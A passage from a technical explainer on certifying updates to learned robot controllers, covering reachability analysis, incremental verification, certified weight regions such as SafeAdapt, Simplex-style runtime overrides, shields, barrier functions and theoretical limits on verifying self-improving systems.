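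Each action a controller takes changes its next input, so a safety proof must cover the network and the vehicle's motion together. Reachability analysis does this. It starts from a set of possible states, computes a set containing every state the vehicle could reach one step later, and repeats this up to a time limit. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the vehicle is safe for that period. The computed sets also include states the vehicle can't reach, so an unsafe state in one of them may be a false alarm. Early tools often made the sets much too large, according to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026).

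Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) compared six tools in *Closing the Loop*, using 12 standard problems with nine simulated systems. Their own tool, CLIPPER, splits both the network and the model of the vehicle's motion. It certified six of the eight problems where the controller met its specification, and computed reachable sets for the four where it did not. No other tool solved a problem that CLIPPER could not.

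The controllers CLIPPER certified are small. One, with 100 neurons, keeps a car at a safe distance from the car ahead for 5 seconds and took half a second to verify. Another, with 192 neurons, controls the orientation of a rotating body for 3 seconds and took 3.5 seconds. The slowest proof, for a robot steering around an obstacle, took more than 14 minutes. Even so, CLIPPER verified a 500-neuron controller for a simple car model in 79 seconds, compared with four and a half hours for an older tool.

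None of the six tools could verify the quadrotor, which has 12 state variables and a controller with three layers of 64 neurons. That network isn't large for robotics, but the number of state variables and the wide range of starting states also make verification difficult.

The proofs cover controllers that receive the vehicle's exact state, whereas the parcel robot has to find a pavement edge in a camera image. The comparison also advances time in fixed steps, often of a tenth of a second or more, so a proof does not cover what happens between steps. If the update responds to a change in the vehicle itself, such as a worn wheel, the developer first needs a new model of how the vehicle moves.

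Motion planners with millions of neurons are too large to verify directly, according to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025). Its method leaves the planner unverified and adds a small, verified controller that keeps the robot close to the planned path. A developer could then update the planner without repeating the controller's proof, but would still need to check each new path.

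Developers can also choose a network that is easier to verify. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, explains how to train a controller together with a certificate that the verifier can check. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses controllers that engineers can write out exactly as Boolean circuits. When reachability analysis fails, its method identifies which actions the controller must change and patches only the relevant part of the circuit. This can turn a rejected update into an acceptable one.

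### Reusing the last proof

A small update to a network should not require a new proof. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool built on this idea. While verifying the original network, IVAN records each split of the problem in a tree whose end points are the cases the verifier could prove. For the updated network, it starts from that tree instead of the unsplit problem, and it removes splits that helped little the first time.

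In one worked example, verifying the updated network from scratch takes nine bounding calculations, while IVAN takes three. On harder tests, IVAN averaged 2.4 times the speed of ordinary verification for image classifiers and 3.8 times for a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks. In the best case, it was 43 times as fast.

Reusing the old proof this way does not weaken the new one, because IVAN recalculates the bounds for every remaining case with the new weights. The old proof only guides the search, so an outdated tree slows the check but does not let an unsafe update through. But the old and new networks must have the same architecture. The updates that Ugare and colleagues had in mind include rounding the weights to save memory. Learning a new kind of street might change the network's behaviour much more, so the old tree may be a poor guide for checking that update.

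*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Olive, a later tool that searches first where a counterexample seems likely. Olive is clearly faster than earlier tools when the property fails and matches IVAN when it holds, so a robot using it could reject an unsafe update sooner.

Checking one update also involves many questions, such as whether the network is safe in each of a hundred lighting conditions. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses findings from one such question to help answer others about the same network. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, tested how much work a related technique saves. The technique stores a range of values at an intermediate layer from which the rest of the network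 is provably correct. If a later question leads to values inside that range, the verifier can stop at that layer.

If a seven-layer network has such a range at layer 3 and 60% of questions fall inside it, the verifier skips four of the seven layers for those questions. This saves $0.6\times4/7$, or about 34% of the work, not counting the work of building and checking the range. In practice, Das and colleagues found that an existing reuse strategy ran at between 0.86 and 1.91 times the speed of verification without reuse. They therefore sample 200 questions first and turn reuse off if it is unlikely to save time. A developer who is counting on reuse to meet a deadline should measure the speedup on their own network.

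Speeding up a verifier helps only when the original proof was possible. Making it 2.4 times faster cuts a 14-minute wait to 6 minutes, but doesn't help with a quadrotor that no tool can verify.

### Certifying a region of weights in advance

The third approach does the proof before anyone knows what the update will be. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, point out that repeating a full validation after every change is often impractical, because it costs too much, takes too long or needs training data that the developer no longer has. They instead compute a locally invariant domain, a connected region $T$ around the current weights in which every model meets a requirement on the old task:

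$$\text{for every } \theta'\in T:\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(\theta',x,y)\right]\le\delta.$$

Here $\theta'$ stands for the updated weights, $x$ is an input and $y$ its correct answer. The function $\phi$ measures error, and $\delta$ is the most error the developer will accept.

A region containing only the current weights would satisfy this definition and forbid all learning, so the aim is to find a large one. The best region could have any shape, which makes it intractable to compute. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mainly use boxes, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. If $\alpha$ stands for these limits, their search works with the expression

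$$|T(\alpha)|+\lambda\left(\delta-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi_{\text{IBP}}(T(\alpha),x_i,y_i)\right),$$

where the first term is the size of the box and $\phi_{\text{IBP}}$ is the worst error that IBP allows anywhere in it, for each of $N$ examples. The search alternates between widening the box and adjusting $\lambda$, which rises while the worst-case error is above the limit. Because this process can overshoot, a final calculation certifies the finished box.

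In service, the learner can use any algorithm and any data. If training pushes a weight past its limit, the software resets the weight to that limit, so even misleading images from the street cannot push performance on the old task below its certified level. In the braking example, suppose training on the new task raises $w_2$ from 0.5 to 1.1. At $x=2$, $y$ would be −0.2 and the robot would no longer brake. Clipping $w_2$ to its limit of 0.6 gives $y=0.8$, so the robot brakes.

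That level is an average, however. An error limit of 5% would allow the robot to fail on every wet street if wet streets made up 5% of the data. The average also comes from a finite sample, so the developer has to allow for chance. For an error between 0 and 1, the worst-case error measured on $N$ examples must be below

$$\delta-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

to certify the limit with confidence $1-\beta$. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the allowance is 3.9 percentage points, so certifying an error of 10% requires a measured worst case of 6.1%. The developer should use fresh examples for this final step, not those used to compute the box.

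#### What the benchmarks showed

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tested the method on images of handwritten digits, split into five pairs that the network learned one after another. Every method retained what it had learned when the network was given the pair each image came from, but lost accuracy with each new pair when the network had to tell all the digits apart without that information. The certified networks were competitive with the alternatives and had a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Results were similar on small colour photographs, although the researchers updated only the last part of the network in that test.

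They also used the method on text classifiers built on large language models. A classifier trained to recognise hate speech in one dataset learned five other datasets, while the method guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on the first. The language models stayed fixed and only a single layer on top of them learned, so these results don't show that the method can certify changes to a whole language model.

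A run with two digit tasks took 43.2 seconds, compared with 16.1 for ordinary training. The extra time is modest, and nearly half of it, 12.9 seconds, went into computing the box, which the developer can do before deployment.

The box can limit learning much more severely. In the hardest digit test, a network confined to an ordinary box reached an accuracy of only 0.20 on its second task. Accuracy rose to 0.73 when the researchers used a small sample of that task in advance to shape the box around the weights that mattered for it. The best result without such a sample was 0.39. The method is therefore least flexible for changes that nobody foresaw. A developer who expects red paint can prepare a much more useful box, but can also train the system on red paint before deployment.

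A larger box isn't necessarily more useful, because the search tends to gain volume by widening the limits on weights that hardly affect the output. The most useful boxes appeared early in the search. IBP's bounds also become looser in deep networks, so the method may have to keep the early layers almost frozen. That would seriously handicap a vision network that needs to recognise a new colour or texture.

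### SafeAdapt: certifying each dangerous choice

Average accuracy is a poor requirement for a robot that must never step off a kerb. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the certified box to reinforcement learning and requires a safe action in every dangerous state. The method has three phases.

1. Engineers label each combination of state and action as unsafe if the action could lead to an unsafe state at the next step. The software lists every state that has at least one unsafe action, together with the safe actions there.
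2. Starting from a policy that is already safe, the software computes a box of weights in which the policy chooses a safe action in every listed state.
3. The policy learns the new task with an ordinary algorithm, and the software clips the weights to the box after every step.

The second phase needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the weights. The choice of action changes abruptly, so Anisimov and colleagues instead use the total probability $p$ that the policy gives to the safe actions. They assume that the deployed system always takes the most probable action, so they need to know how large $p$ must be for that action to be safe.

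Suppose a state has $M$ safe actions, and

$$p>\frac{M}{1+M}.$$

The most probable safe action has a probability of at least $p/M$, the average for the safe actions, which is more than $1/(1+M)$. The unsafe actions have a total probability of $1-p$, which is less than $1/(1+M)$, so none of them can be the most probable action. If the number of safe actions varies between states, the method uses the largest, because the threshold rises with $M$.

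With three safe actions, the threshold is 0.75. A value below it is inconclusive. Suppose the safe actions have a total probability of 0.74 and a single unsafe action has 0.26. If the safe actions have probabilities of 0.40, 0.17 and 0.17, the system takes a safe one. If they have 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, it takes the unsafe one. (The main text of the paper prints one formula that treats any lower value as unsafe, but its appendix proves that this does not follow.)

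#### The Frozen Lake results

In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal without falling into holes in the ice. The new task has the holes in different places, and the agent is told which task it is in. The researchers compared SafeAdapt with plain fine-tuning and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds a penalty for changing weights that were important to the old task. On a 4 by 4 grid, the averages over ten training runs were:

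| Method | Old task: dangerous states with a safe choice | Old task: safe trajectories | Old task: reward | New task: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| EWC | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

All three adaptation methods learned the new task perfectly, so a developer who tested only that task would have no reason to reject any of them. The first column could also mislead, because plain fine-tuning still chose safely in 88% of the dangerous states, but the remaining 12% usually included one on the agent's route. EWC did better, but it only penalizes changes, and a strong enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

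Safety on the old task was less of a problem in a second game, where the agent collects apples and avoids poisoned ones. After plain fine-tuning or EWC, the agent chose safely in 93% of the dangerous states and never visited the other 7%, so all of its trajectories were safe. With SafeAdapt, it chose safely in every dangerous state and earned as much on the new task as with plain fine-tuning.

The first sign that SafeAdapt might reduce performance on the new task appeared on larger grids. On an 8 by 8 version of Frozen Lake, its success rate fell to 0.88, while the other two methods stayed at 1.00. This is weak evidence of a trend, because the reported average and spread could come from a single failure in eight runs.

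#### Where the guarantee ends

SafeAdapt's proof requires a finite list of states and actions, and these grids have at most 64 cells. A street is a continuous space, so it has no such list. Engineers can divide it into cells, but each new variable multiplies the number of cells, and they would still have to show that the policy behaves safely everywhere within each cell.

The engineers must also know which actions are unsafe. The label covers only the next step, which is enough to identify a hole in the next cell. But a car approaching a wall may reach the point where braking no longer helps many steps before it crashes. Engineers could extend the unsafe set to include such states, but they would need a model of how the car moves.

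The certificate covers only the old task. In Frozen Lake, it guarantees that the adapted agent would still avoid the old holes, but the agent may fall into the new ones while it learns. The agent also tries actions at random as it learns, and the proof covers only its most probable action. A robot that learned on the street with this method would therefore need separate protection while it experiments.

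The box may also contain no good policy, which is most likely when the old behaviour is the problem. A drone with a damaged motor may need to respond differently to the same sensor readings, and a box that preserves its old responses could prevent the correction it needs to stay in the air. The method is better suited to adding tasks, such as handling a new kind of street, than to changes that make the old behaviour wrong.

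### Combining the checks

Developers can use the box for frequent small updates and a slower check for the rest. If many weights sit at their limits and performance on the new task has stopped improving, the box is probably too small. The robot can then send the unclipped version to its developer, who tests it in simulation and verifies whatever parts are small enough. If that version passes, the developer computes a new box around it, using data from both the old and the new task.

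While an update is being checked, the robot can keep using the old weights on streets where the evidence for them still applies, and it should stop or turn back on other streets. The developer also has to record the confidence level of each statistical check, because small chances of accepting a bad update add up over many updates.

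## Overriding unsafe actions at run time

An update can pass every check and still produce a dangerous action on a street that none of the checks covered. SafeAdapt, for example, leaves the robot unprotected while it tries out actions on a new task. Developers can add a safeguard, called runtime assurance, that examines each action just before the motors carry it out and replaces unsafe ones.

### The Simplex architecture

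The classic design is Simplex. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while a system was running. It has three parts: a high-performance controller that lacks a safety proof, a simple fallback controller that has one, and a switch that chooses between them.

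The switch has to act before the system is in danger, while recovery is still possible. Engineers therefore work out the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe. An action is recoverable if the system will still be in that region one time step later. The unproven controller can take any recoverable action, but the switch hands control to the fallback as soon as it proposes an unrecoverable one.

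Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, use a simulated rover whose fallback begins by braking as hard as it can. The rover's top speed is 0.8 m/s, it brakes at 1.6 m/s², and it must stay 0.2 m away from obstacles. Its braking distance at top speed is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{0.8^2}{2\times1.6}=0.2\text{ m}.$$

Adding the 0.2 m gap and a 0.01 m allowance for objects that stick out between two sensor beams gives 0.41 m. The switch checks every 0.1 seconds, and the rover travels 0.08 m in that time at top speed, so the switch overrides a command to keep going once the wall is less than 0.49 m away. This threshold assumes current sensor readings. If they were 0.1 seconds old, the wall could be 0.08 m closer than measured, and the threshold would need to be 0.57 m.

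In the worst permitted case, the rover starts braking 0.41 m from the wall. What happens next depends on how well it really brakes:

| Actual deceleration | Braking distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m/s², as assumed | 0.20 m | Stops 0.21 m from the wall |
| 0.8 m/s², on a wet floor | 0.40 m | Stops 0.01 m from the wall |
| 0.4 m/s², on ice | 0.80 m | Hits the wall at about 0.56 m/s |

The switch works as designed in all three cases, but the proof covers only a rover that brakes at 1.6 m/s². If its braking is 5% weaker, the 0.2 m gap is no longer guaranteed. The developer could assume the braking value for ice everywhere, but at top speed the rover would then have to start braking about a metre from every obstacle, even on a dry floor.

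Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce this excess caution in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Before deployment, they certify recoverable regions for many small ranges of conditions. The robot then assembles the region that fits its present conditions, and can also choose among several fallback controllers. On a real wheeled robot following a path, the switch's decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than 10% of the time between control commands. This is a good result for small onboard computers. The robot must still identify its conditions correctly.

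### Shields, barrier functions and predictive filters

Simplex takes control away from the learned controller completely. Other methods remove only the unsafe options or change the proposed action as little as possible.

A shield is a program that blocks unsafe actions, computed from a safety rule and a model of the environment. For example, a robot might move along a row of cells towards a wall and be able to change its speed by at most one cell per step. The software that computes the shield marks every crash as unsafe, then marks every state in which all available actions can lead to an unsafe state, and repeats this until there are no more states to mark. The shield permits only actions that keep the robot in unmarked states. With three free cells ahead and a speed of three, the robot could keep its speed for one more step without crashing. The shield forbids this because at the next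 step even slowing to two would take the robot into the wall.

The survey *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes pre-shields, which offer the learner only safe actions, from post-shields, which replace an unsafe action after the learner chooses it. When chance makes complete safety impossible, a probabilistic shield blocks actions whose probability of staying safe is below a threshold. The number of states limits all these methods. Some shields analyse only the next few steps during operation, but the one the survey describes has no limit on its computing time, so it suits robots that can safely wait for the computation to finish.

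A control barrier function $h$ measures the safety margin in a state. It is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Wang (2026), in *Who Earns the Safety?*, gives the condition for a system that acts in discrete steps:

$$h(x_{t+1})\ge(1-\alpha)\,h(x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the present state and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The margin may shrink by at most the fraction $\alpha$ at each step, so it can approach zero but never become negative. The filter picks the action closest to the proposed one that meets this condition.

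Take a robot at distance $d$ from a wall that can set its speed $u$ directly every 0.1 seconds. With $h=d-0.2$, the condition becomes

$$d-0.1u-0.2\ge(1-\alpha)(d-0.2),\qquad\text{so}\qquad u\le10\alpha(d-0.2).$$

If $\alpha=0.1$, the speed limit in metres per second equals the remaining margin in metres. The filter cuts a proposed speed of 0.8 m/s to 0.5 m/s when the robot is 0.7 m from the wall, and to 0.1 m/s at 0.3 m. The robot slows down smoothly instead of braking hard. But no real robot can change speed instantly, so a barrier for the rover would also have to subtract the braking distance, as in $h=d-0.2-v^2/(2a)$. It would then depend on the same estimate of $a$ as the Simplex switch.

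For each proposed action, a predictive safety filter uses a model of the system to search for a plan that starts with an action as close as possible to the proposal and ends in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill. The system carries out the first action of that plan. If the filter finds no new plan at the next step, the system can finish the old one. This filter might find a way to steer the rover around the wall, whereas the Simplex fallback would just brake.

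| Method | What it needs to know of the dynamics | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | How the system moves under the fallback, and where one more step can take it | Very fast, and works with any learned controller | Takes over too early if the certified region is small |
| Shield | Every transition that matters for safety, usually between a finite number of states | Permits every action that the model shows to be safe | The number of states |
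| Barrier function | How each action changes the safety margin | Small, smooth corrections | Finding a valid function when braking and steering are limited |
| Predictive filter | A model accurate over the whole planning period | Finds alternatives that a fixed fallback would miss | Finishing the calculation in time |

Jäger and colleagues prefer Simplex for small computers. They point out that a barrier filter can switch on and off rapidly near the limit, which wears out motors, and that it may find no permitted action. They argue against predictive methods because a safety calculation gives no protection if it misses its deadline.

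### Retraining after an override: the Neural Simplex Architecture

In the original Simplex, the fallback kept control until a person re-enabled the other controller. This is impractical for a parcel robot that has many deliveries to make. It also leaves the learned controller as it was, so it will probably make the same mistake again. The Neural Simplex Architecture retrains the controller and then returns control to it:

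1. When the neural controller proposes an unrecoverable action, the switch blocks that action and gives control to the fallback.
2. The neural controller continues to propose actions in "shadow mode". An adaptation module simulates each one for a single time step, while the real system follows the fallback.
3. The module uses these simulated results to retrain the network. In the rover's case, an unrecoverable proposal scores −20,000, reaching the target scores 10,000, and every other action has a small penalty that grows with the distance to the target.
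4. The switch returns control once the system is well away from danger.

The rover's fallback stops, turns to a safe heading and drives on until the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. Since an override at top speed happens at 0.49 m, the two controllers don't keep swapping control at the boundary. For other systems, the switch simulates the retrained controller for a short period and returns control only if it proposes nothing unrecoverable. (For the distance rule, the printed formula takes the largest distance to any state that would trigger an override. It should be the smallest.)

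Phan and colleagues ran the rover from 10,000 random starting points in a field of 12 obstacles. The switch intervened in 456 runs, which produced about 71,000 retraining updates. They tested the network without the override from 1,000 starting points. It proposed an unrecoverable action in 100 runs before retraining, 79 after 20,000 updates, 43 after 50,000 and 8 after all 71,000. Retraining also increased the number of runs that reached the target from 865 to 970. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less, probably because the retraining updates concentrated on situations where the controller had failed.

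Their other main test used a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The researchers deliberately undertrained its controller, which then proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs. After only 61 updates, it no longer proposed such a dose in any run.

These are large improvements, and the pancreas result shows that a correction may need little data. However, the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout the rover's training and testing, and both systems were simulations whose dynamics the adaptation module knew. Retraining would be less reliable if the module's one-step simulation were wrong. The retrained rover failed in 8 of 1,000 runs, so it still needed its override. The architecture also has no separate check on updates, so new weights can take control as soon as the system is far enough from danger, and its safety depends entirely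 on the switch and fallback.

The actions a learner trains on strongly affect whether it stops proposing unsafe ones. In a separate test with a pendulum, Phan and colleagues trained some controllers by replacing each unrecoverable action with the fallback's action and learning only from the replacement. These controllers all proposed unrecoverable actions in every one of 1,000 test runs, while controllers that had been penalized for proposing such actions did so in none of the runs.

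#### Successors with an adaptive fallback

The later paper *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) favors training on the fallback's actions while the fallback is in control, because this needs no simulation. Phan and colleagues had avoided such data, since a network that imitates a cautious fallback may perform worse.

More recent work has mostly tried to improve the fallback. In *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments*, Cai, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue that a fixed fallback is unreliable on changing terrain because its proof assumes a fixed model. Each time their fallback takes over, it updates its model of the robot's motion from the latest sensor readings and uses that model to compute new control gains. Their design builds on *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024), in which the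 learner trains on the fallback's recoveries.

*Real-DRL* uses the same approach on a real four-legged robot. After 20 episodes of 15 seconds each, the learner could walk safely with the fallback switched off. In a simulation with uneven ground and ice, the complete system reached its goal in 45 seconds, compared with 56 for the fallback alone, and used 19% less energy. The robot hit an obstacle when controlled by a version of Neural Simplex, and fell when controlled by another runtime assurance method.

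This supports updating the fallback, but the comparison gives only one result per method. The proof also requires a limit on how far the real motion can differ from the updated model, which nobody can know for every surface. *Real-DRL* adds a mechanism that estimates this difference and tries to compensate. The proof covers only the hazards included in the definition of safety. In Cai and colleagues' test, that definition limited forward speed and body height, so the proof did not rule out hitting a tree. An early-training version of their learner collided with an obstacle.

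Two other developments change the switch. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the idea to perception, since a switch can't respond to an obstacle that the sensors have missed. *UniIntervene++* (2026) learns when to intervene and when to hand control back as the policy improves. That may make training more efficient, but it also means that learning can alter the switch's behavior, so such a system would still need a fixed safeguard as a backup.

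### Does an override make learning safe?

The case for overrides is that safety no longer depends on what the system has learned. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove this under three conditions. The safeguard must compute a set of permitted actions that, with high probability, contains no unrecoverable one. The fallback must have its own safety proof, and the learned controller must have no other route to the motors. The probability of a safety violation over $T$ steps is then at most

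$$\Gamma+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t+\eta.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the probability that the true state is ever outside the range the safeguard considers possible, $\varepsilon_t$ is the probability that the safeguard computes the permitted set wrongly at step $t$, and $\eta$ is the remaining risk in the proof of the fallback. The formula doesn't include the learned weights, so the developer can replace them mid-journey without changing the bound, which brings learning close to a Type 0 adaptation.

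The condition has to cover the whole set of actions because a controller can propose many of them. Suppose a safeguard tests actions one at a time and wrongly approves 5% of the unsafe ones. If the controller proposes another action after each rejection, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one unsafe action is approved is 40% after ten unsafe proposals and 92% after fifty. A learner that earns reward for avoiding overrides may drift towards actions the safeguard wrongly approves, even without explicitly retrying.

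An override need not limit performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner trained and deployed with a perfect filter can do as well in the long run as the best safe policy. A perfect filter intervenes only when an action would take the system out of the largest possible safe region. The proof assumes that such a filter exists and that the system's dynamics never change. The second assumption is false for a robot whose wheels are wearing out.

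Critics reply that the policy itself may remain unsafe. In Oh and colleagues' setup, for example, the learner receives the reward for the corrected action, so an unsafe proposal earns as much as the safe action that replaces it, and the learner has no incentive to propose the safe one. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents in various ways and tested them with and without the override. They concluded that training with an override always risks making an agent dependent on it.

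This doesn't contradict Oh and colleagues, whose guarantee applies only with the filter in place. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) recommends using the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections. If the filter stays in place permanently and its assumptions hold, the policy's dependence on it reduces performance but not safety.

But those assumptions can fail, and then the quality of the policy matters again. Suppose one override in 1,000 fails because the brakes are weaker than assumed. A policy that needs one override a day will have a failure about every three years. If learning makes the policy worse and it needs 100 overrides a day, it will have a failure about every ten days. The decline would be easy to miss, because even the worse policy has about a 50% chance of going a week without a failure. Wang calls this the filter-masking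 problem.

#### Monitoring the overrides

Defenders of overrides answer that developers can detect this decay by monitoring the override rate. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) recommends logging proposed and executed actions separately, since frequent corrections can conceal an unsafe policy. In *Real-DRL*'s pole-balancing test, the fallback rarely had to act after episode 50, which is good evidence that the learner had improved. A rise in overrides after an update would be an equally clear warning that the learner had become less safe.

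A low override rate doesn't by itself show that a controller is safe. Wang trained several controllers for heating buildings and measured how much two safety layers corrected them. Training one neural network to rely less on these layers cut its average correction from 0.590 to 0.229, but violations of the temperature limits in the executed actions rose from 0.050 to 0.159. Wang therefore also measures how unsafe the controllers' proposed actions are before correction, and repeats the tests with the last safety layer switched off. With that layer off, the same network's simulated energy use rose from about 590 kWh to 2.6 million kWh.

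Override counts can also be misleading when the safeguard relies on a wrong assumption. A rover that is programmed to assume good braking will drive towards a wall on ice without any extra overrides, because its switch classifies every action as recoverable until the last moment. The developer therefore also needs to compare the outcome of each override with the predicted outcome. If the safeguard predicted that the rover would stop in 0.20 m and it took 0.24 m, its braking was about 17% weaker than assumed, and the developer can discover this before a crash.

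### When the system must learn the dynamics

When engineers have no reliable model, or their model stops being accurate, they can measure the rover's braking in operation and use a cautious estimate. If the measurements suggest a deceleration of 1.6 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.1, subtracting three standard deviations gives 1.3, and the braking distance at top speed rises from 0.20 to 0.25 m. But the estimate covers only the surfaces on which braking was measured. A rover that always brakes gently also provides little data on emergency braking, which the fallback needs.

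Oh and colleagues note that methods of this kind generally need a rough model, a small region already known to be safe and a backup controller before learning starts. These methods give high-probability guarantees, but versions that use Gaussian processes become impractical for large systems.

For tasks such as handling loose objects, engineers may have no equations to work from. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) computes a safety filter inside a learned model. In tests on a robot arm handling a bag of sweets, the filter reduced spills from a weak policy, which spilled in 73% of attempts without it, and did not interfere with a strong one. The filter is useful, but like the learned filter of Li, Tang and Azizan, it has no proof that covers the network's errors.

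Even an exact model may not be enough, because a filter that correctly predicts an accident must also find an action that prevents it. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026), a filter with an exact simulator made robot policies safer in all eight tests, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. One policy improved from 40.4% safe episodes to 63.4%, which left more than a third of its episodes unsafe.

Wan and colleagues also prove a limit for any safeguard whose sensors can't reliably distinguish two conditions that call for different decisions, such as wet pavement and ice. Suppose full speed is safe on the wet pavement but not on the ice. Write $p_{\text{ice}}$ for the probability that the safeguard approves full speed on ice, and $p_{\text{wet}}$ for the probability that it blocks full speed on wet pavement. Then

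$$p_{\text{ice}}+p_{\text{wet}}+\delta\ge1,$$

where $\delta$ is the largest difference between the probabilities of any sensor result in the two conditions. If $\delta=0.3$ and the developer accepts a 1% error on ice, the safeguard must block full speed on wet pavement at least 69% of the time. Better software can't change this. The developer can add a sensor that increases $\delta$, keep the robot away from icy streets, or have it drive at a speed that is safe on both surfaces.

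### When no safe fallback exists

The artificial pancreas can't remove insulin from the body. If the patient has received too much, its fallback can only turn off the pump. The switch therefore has to block a dose while the patient's blood sugar still looks normal, based on a prediction of how the insulin already delivered will act. If the patient then skips a meal, that prediction may be wrong, and the fallback can take no further action.

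Handing control to a person often doesn't work. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) points out that emergency braking has to work faster than a human can react. Restoring earlier weights can also fail. *Who Improves the Robot?* notes that an old policy cannot undo a mechanical fault or a change in friction. Stopping can be dangerous too, for example if the robot is halfway across a railway line.

Where possible, the developer should keep the system out of states that have no fallback. For example, the robot can wait until the far side of the line is clear before it crosses. Several fallbacks with different strengths can cover more states than one can. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method for when engineers have verified a backup for only part of the environment. Outside that part, the method rewards the learner for moving back towards states that the model covers. This lowers the risk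 but does not guarantee recovery, and a drone that has lost a motor may not be able to do better.

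## Setting a risk limit over many updates, and what no check can guarantee

A robot with no good fallback depends on never installing a bad update, but any statistical check will occasionally accept one. A check with 95% confidence can accept an unsafe update 5% of the time. If the parcel robot proposes 50 updates over its life, all of them unsafe, and the check's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 92%. The same calculation applies to a runtime safeguard with that error rate facing 50 unsafe actions.

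Developers can limit this with an error budget. They choose the maximum chance of accepting any unsafe update over the robot's life, say 1%, and divide it equally among the 50 updates, so each gets 0.02%. The chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances, so the total stays within 1% even if the errors are related.

The simulation test for fewer than one failure in 10,000 deliveries needs about 30,000 failure-free runs at 95% confidence. The stricter check, at 99.98% confidence, needs about 85,000, which is less than three times as many. An update that fails once in a million deliveries would still pass the stricter check 92% of the time.

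### A ceiling for checks with fixed evidence

Arsenios Scrivens reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*. Write $\delta_n$ for the probability that the check accepts update $n$ if it is unsafe, and $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ (the true positive rate) for the probability that it accepts update $n$ if it is safe. Scrivens wants a system that updates forever to satisfy

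$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\delta_n<\infty\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\mathrm{TPR}_n=\infty.$$

The finite sum bounds the total risk. The infinite sum means the system never stops accepting safe updates, which rules out a check that rejects everything.

Now suppose the check accepts or rejects each update based on features it computes, such as the average size of the weights. Safe and unsafe updates overlap if any set of feature values that safe updates can produce could also come from unsafe ones. Scrivens proves that if they overlap and the check's error rate falls as a power law, meaning $\delta_n\le c/n^p$ with $p>1$, then no such check can meet both conditions.

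The proof is short. Let $P^+$ and $P^-$ be the distributions of the features for safe and unsafe updates, and $A_n$ the set of feature values that the check accepts at step $n$. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the integral of a product, gives

$$\mathrm{TPR}_n=\int_{A_n}\frac{dP^+}{dP^-}\,dP^-\;\le\;C\,\delta_n^{\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, and $C$ depends on how different the two distributions are but not on $n$. Lowering the error rate therefore forces down the acceptance of safe updates too. Substituting the power law gives

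$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\mathrm{TPR}_n\;\le\;C\,c^{\beta}\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n^{p\beta}},$$

which is finite whenever $p\beta>1$. The theorem assumes distributions for which a suitable $\beta$ exists, and two bell curves of equal width qualify. If their centres are one standard deviation apart and $\delta_n=0.01/n^2$, then $\beta=3/4$ gives $C=4.48$ and a total of at most 0.37. Even if every proposal were safe, the system could expect to accept fewer than one of them, ever.

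Some schedules that fall more slowly, such as $1/(n\ln^2 n)$, escape this argument. Scrivens therefore also proves a ceiling for any finite number of updates $N$ and any total risk budget $B$. The best policy is to spend the budget equally, and the expected number of accepted safe updates is then at most

$$N\cdot\mathrm{TPR}(B/N),\qquad \mathrm{TPR}(\delta)=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\delta)+\Delta\right).$$

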